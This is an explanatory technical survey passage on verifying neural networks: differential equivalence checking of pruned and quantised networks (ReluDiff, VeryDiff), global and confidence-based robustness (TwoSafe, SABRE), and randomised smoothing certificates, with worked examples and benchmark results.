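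A verifier can often be more precise if it also knows whether each neuron is on, off or unstable. It therefore computes ordinary bounds for f and g alongside the bounds on D. These are the nine possible combinations, with D now standing for the difference before the ReLU:

| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | D |
| on | off | z_f |
| off | on | −z_g |
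| unstable | off | ReLU(z_f) |
| off | unstable | −ReLU(z_g) |
| unstable | on | D + ReLU(−z_f) |
| on | unstable | D − ReLU(−z_g) |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and D |

The first four rows are exact. The next two reuse the relaxation the verifier has already computed for the unstable neuron. Only the last three rows add a new error to the difference, and this error is small if the networks are similar. If g's neuron is on, for instance, z_f can fall below 0 only by as much as the two neurons differ. If both neurons are unstable, the size of D limits the error, however wide each neuron's range. In the example, z_f and z_g each vary by about 2, but D is at most 0.15.

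Differences can still grow with depth. The term W_f·D multiplies an existing difference by the next layer's weights, so any layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1 can enlarge it. Each layer may also add a new difference.

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff was an early tool of this kind. It represents bounds as linear expressions in the inputs where possible and uses plain intervals where a ReLU prevents this. If the bounds on the difference are too wide, the tool tests a fixed number of sample inputs for a violation. It then works backwards through both networks and compares their gradients, which show how strongly each input affects the output difference. ReluDiff splits the range of the most influential input and repeats the analysis on each half.

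Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the gain by comparing a network that has two hidden layers of two neurons each with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting separate interval bounds gives an output difference between −25.76 and 22.93. ReluVal, applied to the joined network, narrows this range only to −21.36 to 19.13, even though it keeps linear expressions. The first pass of ReluDiff gives −0.53 to 6.81.

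ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for aircraft advisories, digit recognition and human activity recognition. None of the existing tools in the comparison proved more than 413. These results concern closely related networks, and the method requires both networks to have the same structure. NeuroDiff, by the same team, approximates the differences more precisely and outperforms ReluDiff. Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that NeuroDiff's implementation checks only one chosen output, usually the predicted class, rather than all outputs as ε-equivalence requires.

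Teuber and colleagues then applied the idea to zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. It propagates one zonotope for f, one for g and one for the difference, and all three share noise terms. For the second neuron in the example, D is 0.1 + 0.05·e1 before the ReLU. Both neurons are unstable, so VeryDiff encloses the new difference between two parallel lines and obtains

0.025 + 0.05·e1 + 0.075·e5

This ranges from −0.10 to 0.15. The lower end is looser than the 0 found by reasoning directly about the ReLU, but the largest absolute difference is still 0.15. The same kind of relaxation gave 0.62 for the joined network.

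If the bound exceeds ε, VeryDiff splits the range of one input in half and computes a new bound for each half. It doesn't split neurons, so the paper doesn't claim that the method is complete.

### VeryDiff's results on ε-equivalence

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with four other tools on pairs of networks in which the second was a pruned copy of the first. Pruning had removed 5 to 30 per cent of the neurons in the ACAS Xu pairs, where ε was 0.05, and 5 per cent in the MNIST pair, where ε was 1. The MNIST queries allowed either every pixel to change slightly or 15 to 24 chosen pixels to take any value. The researchers excluded queries that failed at the centre of the region, leaving 306 for ACAS Xu and 701 for MNIST. Each tool had two minutes per query.

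| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu queries. On MNIST it proved twice as many queries as α,β-CROWN but found far fewer counterexamples, probably because it lacks the gradient attacks that α,β-CROWN runs first. No query can be both proved and violated, so with VeryDiff's 352 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 110 counterexamples, the two tools together settled at least 462 of the 701 MNIST queries.

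On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster than α,β-CROWN by a median factor of 15 on ACAS Xu and 517 on MNIST. The authors caution that the MNIST factor may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons under the settings they used. This doesn't affect the number of solved queries. Every tool ran on a single processor thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed for GPUs. The experiment doesn't show how the comparison would turn out on a GPU.

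When VeryDiff subtracts the two separate zonotopes instead of using the difference zonotope, its number of proofs on MNIST falls from 352 to 23. On ACAS Xu it falls only from 150 to 149, so VeryDiff's lead there must come from something else, most likely its fast zonotopes combined with input splitting. Input splitting keeps the joined network's errors small with five inputs but is not feasible with 784, so on MNIST the bounds have to be tight without it.

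In 2024, Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged the view that joined networks are inefficient, using a method that runs α,β-CROWN on them. The comparison above suggests that specialised tools still prove more when the two networks have similar weights. For finding counterexamples on MNIST, a joined network with a good attack worked better.

NeuroDiff had to be compared separately, with VeryDiff checking the same single output. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST queries to its 410. VeryDiff also found more counterexamples in both sets of queries.

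### Why equivalence is hard to decide

Deciding whether two networks violate ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, so proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete.

The first part shows that a violation can be checked in polynomial time, given the right list of which neurons are on and which are off in both networks. With this pattern fixed, both networks are linear, so a linear program can determine whether any input with this pattern violates the property.

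The second part shows that an equivalence checker could solve the ordinary verification problem for a single network, which is NP-complete. Suppose the problem is to decide whether some input x to a network N meets certain conditions on x and N(x). Let m(x) be the largest amount by which x misses any of these conditions, so that m(x) ≤ 0 if x meets all of them. A ReLU network can compute m, because the maximum of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a).

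For ε-equivalence, the 2021 proof compares N with a second network that consists of N and an encoding of the conditions. A suitable second network is

N(x) + ReLU(ε − ReLU(m(x)))

The added term equals ε if x meets every condition and is smaller otherwise. Teuber and colleagues count a difference of exactly ε as a violation, so the two networks violate ε-equivalence only at an input that solves the original problem.

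For top-1 equivalence, let the first network always choose class 1. The second network gives class 1 the score m(x) and class 2 the score −m(x), so it chooses class 2 exactly where m(x) is negative. If m(x) is 0, the second network's classes tie, which does not count as a violation. The networks therefore disagree only on inputs that satisfy every condition of the single-network problem strictly. The reduction works only if that problem stays NP-complete when all its conditions are strict inequalities, which the 2024 paper proves first.

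In practice, bounding differences helps greatly with ε-equivalence and not at all with top-1 equivalence.

### Why a small difference does not settle the class

To check top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each ordered pair of classes j and k (90 pairs for ten classes). The program computes how far j's score could exceed k's in g when k has the highest score in f. If j's score cannot exceed k's for any pair, the networks always choose the same class. VeryDiff also adds the difference zonotope to these programs as a constraint, which should tighten the bounds.

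In the experiments, using the difference zonotope reduced the number of top-1 queries that VeryDiff proved from 895 to 885 on the pruned MNIST networks, and from 1,433 to 1,401 on networks that had been pruned and then retrained. VeryDiff also found fewer counterexamples in both cases. The extra computation took time that the tool could otherwise have spent splitting the input region further.

The small networks show why the constraint helps so little. VeryDiff proves that f − g is at most 0.10 in the square of radius 0.5. If f is positive, this guarantees only that g is greater than −0.10, so g might still classify the input as B. A bound of 0.01 would not be enough either, because f could be 0.001 and g could then still be negative. The true difference would be enough to show that g is positive whenever f is, since g is never smaller than f here, but this is because only one weight has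 changed. When many weights change, the difference can take either sign, and Teuber and colleagues argue that no choice of relaxation can then overcome the problem.

For inputs far enough from f's decision boundary, the earlier margin argument still proves that g predicts the same class as f, but ordinary bounds on g are often enough to prove this too. Bounding the difference between the networks' outputs is more useful when the property requires agreement only where f has a margin, as in δ-top-1 equivalence.

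### Quantised and pruned networks

Differential verification suits a network and a copy of it with rounded weights, because the two have the same structure and their weights differ only slightly. The original tests of ReluDiff used such pairs, with 32-bit weights in one network and 16-bit weights in the other.

Many quantised networks also round the output of every neuron, which the table of ReLU cases doesn't cover. Suppose g rounds the outputs of both hidden neurons to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Each can then be off by a further 0.05, and since the output weights are 1 and −1, the bound on the difference rises from 0.15 to 0.25. In a deeper network, every layer adds a rounding error, which the next layer carries forward. According to Teuber and colleagues, QEBVerif (2023) is sound and complete for quantised networks but does not apply directly to other kinds.

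Pruning can remove single weights or whole neurons. Removing a weight is the same as setting it to 0, so the network's structure stays the same and the rules apply unchanged. Removing a neuron makes its layer narrower, so the layer's neurons no longer correspond one to one with those in the original network. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with a dummy neuron that always outputs 0. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) does this in a tool that gives probabilistic guarantees.

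Removing the second neuron from f leaves ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.75. After padding, the second neuron is unstable in f and off in the pruned network, so the difference is ReLU(x1 − x2). In the square of radius 0.5, the difference is at most 1, and it reaches 1 at (1.5, 0.5). The bound is exact but large. We can prove a small ε only if the removed neurons contribute little to the output throughout the region.

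Padding doesn't help if the networks have different numbers of layers, because differential verification pairs each layer of one network with a layer of the other. This leaves the joined network and tools such as NNEquiv and MILPEquiv for comparing a deep network with a shallower one trained to imitate it.

Two networks can also have identical weights but different activation functions. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run on encrypted data, so the server's owner never sees the data. The encryption scheme supports addition and multiplication but not ReLU, so engineers replace each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate only within a chosen range. Outside this range, the polynomial quickly grows very large and can corrupt the output.

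Engineers usually choose the ranges by observing the network on sample data. Kern and colleagues searched for inputs that push neurons outside such ranges by slightly rotating test images and adding noise. For one CIFAR-10 network, they succeeded with 46.7% of the images. Their method first proves a range for each neuron and then uses differential zonotopes to bound the gap between the original network and the polynomial one. The two networks have identical weights, so the term (W_f − W_g)·a_g is zero, and all new differences come from the polynomials. If each polynomial in our small network f were within 0.02 of the ReLU, the output would change by at most 0.04. No input in the permitted range can push a neuron outside its proved range, but the CIFAR-10 network was less accurate with proved ranges (75.13%) than with ranges from sample data (77.28%).

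### What happens as the weights drift apart

The advantage of differential verification shrinks as the second network moves away from the first. In the running example we can vary the altered weight and compare the upper bounds on g − f in the square of radius 0.5:

| Altered weight in g | Joined network, zonotopes | Differential bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
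| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At 0.99 the joined network's bound is 34 times too large, but at 0.5 it is about 1.3 times too large. The error in this bound depends mostly on the range of each neuron's input, which changes little from row to row. The differential bound is proportional to the change in the weight, and it stays exact here because the network has only one hidden layer.

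In 2021, Teuber and colleagues found a similar pattern on larger networks when they ran ReluDiff on ACAS Xu networks. ReluDiff proved equivalence quickly when the second network differed from the first only in having rounded weights, with a mean weight difference of about 0.00009. For retrained networks, with a mean difference of about 0.48, it was much slower than NNEquiv and timed out for small values of ε.

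Retraining does not always cancel the advantage of the difference zonotope. The 2024 experiments included MNIST networks that had been retrained to recover their accuracy after losing 21% or 51% of their weights. On these networks, VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 ε-equivalence queries with the difference zonotope, more than four times the 106 it proved without it, but still left most of the queries unproved.

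In tests of δ-top-1 equivalence on small networks, VeryDiff gained less from tracking differences when the networks had four hidden layers than when they had two. Teuber and colleagues attribute this partly to larger total weight differences and suspect that relaxation errors also build up from layer to layer. They suggest that engineers who plan to verify equivalence make their networks wider rather than deeper.

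## Extending guarantees beyond one input's neighbourhood

Most of the image proofs so far cover a small box around one test image, and a new image will almost never lie inside such a box. Two people's handwritten 7s differ at some pixel by nearly the full range of values, so a box of radius 0.1 around one excludes the other. Teuber and colleagues criticise earlier work on equivalence for covering only such small parts of the input space. They also cite Geng and others (2023), who object that a box around a data point is not necessarily a meaningful set of inputs. The box includes faint noise patterns that no camera would record and excludes the same digit shifted by one pixel.

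A proof around a test image rules out every attack on that image within the stated radius. Such proofs also allow a fair comparison of networks. If the test images are a random sample of the images a network will receive, its certified accuracy estimates how often it will be both correct and provably stable on new ones. The estimate does not show which new images are safe, so a user has to run the verifier on each one to find out. A guarantee given before the images are known has to cover a whole region of inputs.

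### Global robustness

Global robustness limits how far the outputs can differ for any pair of nearby inputs in a region X:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε for all x and y in X with ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ r

The small network f has a true Lipschitz constant of 2, so it meets this condition on the whole plane with ε = 2r. For example, any two inputs at most 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.2 apart. This version suits networks whose output is a quantity. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions.

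For a classifier, the obvious version requires class(f(x)) = class(f(y)) for every such pair. No network that uses more than one class can satisfy this on a connected region. If the network assigns one input to A and another to B, a path within the region can connect them in steps no longer than r. The class must change at some step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample. For f, the inputs (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.38) are such a pair, with outputs of −0.01 and 0.01. Better training does not help, because even a perfect classifier has a boundary between its classes.

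### Leaving out uncertain inputs

In 2024 Athavale and others proposed requiring stability only where the network's confidence is high. For a threshold δ, the property becomes

if ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ r and f's confidence at x exceeds δ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

On a decision boundary, two classes share the largest score, so neither can have a confidence above 0.5. Any confidence threshold δ of at least 0.5 therefore excludes the boundary, and a higher δ also excludes a strip on either side of it.

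The softmax function makes this condition awkward for a verifier, because it contains exponentials and most tools reason about linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues replace it with a condition on the scores. Suppose class i has a confidence of at least δ:

exp(s_i) ≥ δ · (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Moving all the exp(s_i) terms to the left gives

(1 − δ) · exp(s_i) ≥ δ · (sum of exp(s_j) over all other classes j)

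Every term in the sum is positive, so the left side is also at least δ·exp(s_j) for each rival j on its own. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

s_i − s_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every other class j

The required gap is ln 9 = 2.20 for δ = 0.9 and ln 99 = 4.60 for δ = 0.99.

The gap condition is equivalent to the confidence threshold when there are two classes, but with more classes it also admits some outputs below the threshold. At a gap of ln 9, the winner's exponential is at least nine times each rival's, so its confidence can be as low as 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69 with four rivals and 0.5 with nine. A proof based on the gap is still sound, because it covers every input above the threshold. But the verifier may find an apparent counterexample whose confidence is below δ, which it must discard before continuing.

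For f at r = 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2 between neighbours, so if f is more than 0.2 from zero at x, it has the same sign at any neighbour y. A distance of 0.2 from zero corresponds to a confidence of 0.55, so f satisfies the property on the whole plane with δ = 0.55.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this property can be too strict. If a small change to an input moves the network's answer from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60% confidence, the property is violated, even though a system that rejects answers below 80% confidence would never act on "cat". Their symmetric version therefore requires the same class only if the confidence exceeds δ at both x and y. The original, asymmetric version implies the symmetric one at the same threshold.

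The asymmetric and symmetric properties differ for f at r = 0.5 and δ = 0.7. At (1, 0.85), f is 0.95, which gives class A a confidence of 0.72, while at (1, 0.35), f is −0.05 and the answer is B. This pair violates the asymmetric property. The symmetric property holds throughout the square from 0 to 2, because f never falls below −0.75 there, so confidence in B never reaches 0.7. The symmetric property makes sense only if something is done with rejected answers, such as having a person review them. It also allows an attacker to turn an accepted answer into a rejected one.

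### Agreement where the reference network is confident

Teuber and colleagues apply the same idea to two networks. A network g is *δ-top-1 equivalent* to f on a region if it predicts the same class as f on every input in that region where f's confidence is at least δ. The definition does not constrain g's confidence.

The networks f and g are not top-1 equivalent on the square from 0 to 2, since they disagree at (1, 0.35). But g − f always lies between 0 and 0.2 on this square, so g is positive whenever f is, and g is at most 0 whenever f is at most −0.2. They are therefore δ-top-1 equivalent on the whole square for δ = 0.55. The guarantee excludes only a strip near the decision boundary.

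The threshold also gives difference bounds the margin they lacked for ordinary top-1 equivalence. With δ = 0.9, f's winning score leads by at least 2.20, while g's needs no minimum lead, so each score can differ by up to 1.09 between the networks without changing the winner. VeryDiff uses the same linear programs as for top-1 equivalence, except that the lead required in f rises from 0 to ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Finding a violation of δ-top-1 equivalence is still NP-hard.

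Teuber and colleagues conjecture that difference bounds help most when δ is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Near 0.5, the property approaches ordinary top-1 equivalence, for which the bounds don't help. Near 1, so few inputs qualify that a verifier can often succeed without the bounds.

### The particle-jet experiment

Teuber and colleagues tested δ-top-1 equivalence on networks that sort particle jets into five classes. At the Large Hadron Collider, custom hardware must reduce the collision data in real time before ordinary computers can process it. A network for this task must be very small, so pruning is attractive.

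The researchers trained four networks with 16 inputs and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. They removed 10 to 50 per cent of the neurons from each and briefly retrained the smaller networks, which gave 40 pairs. The input regions were boxes defined by 0.1 to 3 standard deviations of the normalised inputs. Testing each pair with five box sizes and eight values of δ from 0.5 to 1 − 10^-7 gave 1,600 queries, each limited to ten minutes.

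VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the queries. Seventeen of the 40 pruned networks had plainly stopped working, with accuracy down from about 75% to below 57%. But these 17 account for at most 680 queries, so at least 747 counterexamples came from pairs with nearly equal accuracy. Two networks can therefore have the same test accuracy and still disagree on inputs that one of them classifies with high confidence.

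Of the 173 queries without a counterexample, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. The lowest δ for which it proved agreement was 0.9. α,β-CROWN gave guarantees for ten of the networks, and VeryDiff matched or improved on its threshold for each. The tools tied on three networks, where both proved agreement only for δ = 1 − 10^-7. This guarantee is very weak because it applies only when f's highest score leads the next by at least 16.1.

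The difference zonotope accounts for only a small part of VeryDiff's lead. Without it, the tool still proved 73 queries, although none at δ = 0.9. The difference zonotope mattered more for speed and at the lower thresholds. For one pair of networks, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without the difference zonotope, it covered only 19% of the input region in ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits.

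A second experiment used networks that distinguish two varieties of rice from seven measurements. With two classes, the score gap is exact. Tracking differences raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236 for networks that were only pruned, and from 339 to 347 for those also retrained.

### Comparing two runs of one network

A verifier can treat global robustness as a comparison between two copies of the same network that receive different inputs. The difference D between the copies can be anywhere between −r and r at the input, and the verifier propagates it through each layer.

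The hard part is to describe the two inputs. If they share all their noise terms they are always equal, and if they share none the verifier no longer knows that they are close. Athavale and colleagues give them one noise term in common and one each of their own. For a coordinate between 0 and 2 and r = 0.1, this gives

x1 = 1 + 0.95·e1 + 0.05·e2 and y1 = 1 + 0.95·e1 + 0.05·e3

The term e1 moves both inputs together, while e2 and e3 move them up to 0.1 apart. These expressions describe exactly the pairs of inputs that lie in the range and within r of each other. The researchers call the result a differential halo zonotope and used Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, to check that it is exact.

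On the square from 0 to 2, the input of f's second neuron differs by at most 0.2 between the two runs. Propagating the difference zonotope shows that f(x) − f(y) lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Subtracting separate ranges for the two runs would only bound the difference by 4, while its true maximum is 0.2. The bound of 0.3 proves confidence-based global robustness on the square for δ = 0.58, close to the 0.55 found by hand.

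If the bound is too loose, the verifier has to split the problem. Cutting the region in two would be unsound, because a verifier that cut the square at x2 = 1 and checked each half separately would never compare (1, 0.99) with (1, 1.01). The tool TwoSafe instead halves the range of a noise term. Halving the range of the shared term gives two pieces, in which x2 runs from 0 to 1.05 and from 0.95 to 2. These overlap enough that every pair falls within at least one piece.

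Athavale and colleagues ran TwoSafe on four networks with a limit of two hours per query. The table shows the lowest δ for which TwoSafe found a proof, among tested values from 0.6 to 0.99.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | r | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
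| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The tool from 2024 verified only the law school network. On the others it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. Earlier verifiers for global robustness handled at most tens of neurons, so 500 neurons is a large step, but the radii are tiny. The activity network's inputs run from −1 to 1, and a radius of 0.001 is 0.05% of that range. At a radius of 0.01 and δ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a pair of inputs that violates the symmetric property and therefore the asymmetric one.

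The number of neurons again does not reliably predict how long verification takes. The activity network has more neurons than ACAS Xu, but verification took about a second at r = 0.001, whereas ACAS Xu took 6,742 seconds for the asymmetric property at δ = 0.7. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The region for ACAS Xu covered only part of the possible inputs.

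### Splitting on differences

Fukuda and colleagues study the numerical version of global robustness, which doesn't involve classes or confidence. Their tool, SABRE, adds branch and bound to RaVeN, an existing method that bounds the differences between two runs layer by layer. SABRE splits on the sign of D, which is whether a neuron's input is larger in one run or the other, while ordinary branch and bound splits on whether the neuron is on or off.

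The example shows why this can work better. The bound of 0.3 on f(x) − f(y) is loose because the relaxation for the second neuron allows its output to differ between the runs even when D is 0. If D is at least 0, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and D, and if D is at most 0, it lies between D and 0. The bound on f(x) − f(y) falls to 0.2, the true limit, in both cases. Splitting on whether the neuron is on in one run leaves the bound at 0.3, so the verifier would have to split on the other run as well, giving four parts instead of two.

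The evaluation covered 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. SABRE first runs RaVeN and splits only if that fails. For comparison, the researchers built two versions that split on single neurons, and the table includes the one that solved more problems overall.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting on single neurons | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
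| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 9 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 98 | 204 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. The choice of split matters, since choosing differences at random added only 116 problems instead of 204.

On CIFAR-10, splitting on single neurons worked better overall, but the result depended on the distance between the two inputs. At a distance of 1/256, single-neuron splitting solved an additional 16 problems and SABRE an additional 5. At 3/256, the figures were 4 and 8. When the inputs are very close, the difference bounds are already narrow, so splitting them gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also had many more unstable neurons than the other image networks.

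SABRE remains incomplete because, even after fixing the sign of every difference, it only bounds each difference after a ReLU between 0 and D. The exact value depends on which neurons are on, and SABRE never splits on that. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split in future work, which raises the question of when to switch between them.

For the image networks, the "global" property compared pairs of inputs only within a box of radius 2/256 to 12/256 around one seed image, so the objection about small boxes still applies. It applies less to the ACAS Xu problems, because their regions follow from the aircraft's operating limits.

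### When the network is confident and wrong

Like plain stability, confidence-based global robustness holds for a network that gives every input the same answer, however often that answer is wrong. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing f by 10 leaves its answers unchanged but keeps its confidence at or below 0.58 on the square from 0 to 2, so at δ = 0.6 no input qualifies and the property holds for every radius. Multiplying f by 10 also leaves its answers unchanged, but at r = 0.1 it raises the lowest threshold for which the Lipschitz argument works from 0.55 to 0.88. A threshold of 0.9 has a practical meaning only if the network is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

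Teuber and colleagues point to research on training calibrated networks, whose confidence matches how often they are right. Calibration would supply only part of this missing premise, because it describes an average over data like the test set, while a global property also covers inputs unlike any in that set. Even a perfectly calibrated network is wrong on one in ten of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9.

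Relying on a network's confidence is easier to justify for equivalence than for global robustness. Equivalence is checked in order to replace a reference network f, which is assumed to be trustworthy, including in its confidence. If f is confidently wrong on an input that the proof covers, a δ-top-1 equivalent network g makes the same mistake, so the replacement adds no new errors on those inputs. Global robustness concerns a single network, so there is no trusted reference to compare it with.

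The proof still doesn't constrain g on inputs where f's confidence is below δ. Engineers can estimate how common such inputs are by running f on recorded data and counting those that fall below the threshold. If 40% do, g could disagree with f on any of them.

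## Statistical guarantees for models too large for proof

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and many language models are hundreds of times larger. For models this large, researchers instead use random sampling, which only requires running the model many times.

Sampling can support two kinds of claim. The first concerns a single input, for example that, with 99.9% confidence, no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer. This covers every change within that size, including one that an attacker picks, and the only doubt is whether the random sample was unrepresentative. The second concerns a share of inputs, for example that two models disagree on at most 0.03% of requests. This allows rare violations, which an attacker can search for.

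### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing supports claims about every small change to one input, but it replaces the classifier to do so. It takes any base classifier f and adds independent normal noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each coordinate of the input. The *smoothed classifier* returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy input, in effect a majority vote over many noisy copies.

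Suppose that f gives the winning class with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every input within ℓ2 distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

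The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most from a change to the input. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that give the winning class with probability p before the move, the worst has a straight decision boundary at right angles to the move, at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. For this classifier, the probability of the winning class falls to

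Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, a move of 1.0 lowers the worst classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.63, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 0.5, where the vote is tied. Every other base classifier keeps a probability at least as high, so the radius is valid for any f. No larger radius follows from p alone, because the worst classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

The argument doesn't use the internal structure of f, so it applies to networks of any size and architecture. Like other ℓ2 guarantees, however, the guarantee covers only small changes when every pixel changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows all colour values to change at once by only a third of a step each.

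### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get this class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the class's true probability, using the Clopper–Pearson method for proportions.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

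The second step needs new copies because a class that won by luck in the first sample would look more common than it is. The failure probability α, usually 0.001, is the largest chance that the procedure returns too large a radius. With this α, a count of 9,930 out of 10,000 gives a lower bound of 0.99, and so a radius of 1.16 for σ = 0.5.

The number of copies limits the radius. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound is α^(1/n). This gives a radius of 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, even if f assigns the same class to every possible input. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

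### The certificate does not cover the original network

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier can behave quite differently. Suppose the base classifier is the small network f, with σ = 0.5. At (0.37, 0.37), f is −0.01, so it returns B. About 63% of noisy copies of this point also give B, so the smoothed classifier is certified to return B within a radius of 0.17. The point (0.4, 0.4) is only 0.04 away, but f is 0.05 there and returns A. The smoothed classifier still returns B at (0.4, 0.4), so the certificate is correct, but the same guarantee would be false for f.

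To benefit from the certificate, users must therefore run the noisy vote on every input they classify. This takes less computation than certification, because finding a clear winner requires fewer noisy copies than bounding its probability tightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies. The system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, and this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker may also be able to make the system abstain by changing an image, within its certified radius, until the vote is nearly tied.

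*LipNeXt*, which develops a competing method based on Lipschitz constants, objects that a smoothing certificate can be false and is therefore unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. But the risk can be made very small. With 100,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The paper also objects to the amount of computation smoothing requires, which is harder to answer.

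### Accuracy and cost

An ordinary network classifies noisy images badly. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, far larger than the changes the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. A later approach uses a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures) to remove most of the noise before applying an existing classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one function.

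The denoiser makes mistakes, so the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that leads to especially harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They placed a denoiser with 552 million parameters in front of a classifier with 87 million. The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet with earlier results.

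| ℓ2 radius | Training on noisy images (2019) | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | Diffusion denoiser, training on harmful noise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from 100 images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points. The improvement since 2019 is much larger than this error, but the gain over 2022 is less certain. Accuracy without an attack was 79% for the classifiers used at the two smaller radii and 68% for those used at the two larger ones.

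On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues list a 2019 smoothed classifier with a certified accuracy of 63.4% at radius 0.5. The Lipschitz network discussed earlier reached 53.3% at a smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), but its certificates involve no sampling.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the cost for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce it:

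- *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets larger radii from the same samples. If a method bounds the probability of every rival class separately, it normally has to divide α among all 1,000 classes. The paper's method typically divides it among the equivalent of three to five.
- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.
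- *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then uses a single calibration step to turn its predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that require less computation, with what it calls marginal guarantees. A marginal guarantee limits how often certificates are wrong on average over many inputs, so it is weaker than the original certificate's guarantee, which limits the probability of failure for each input separately.

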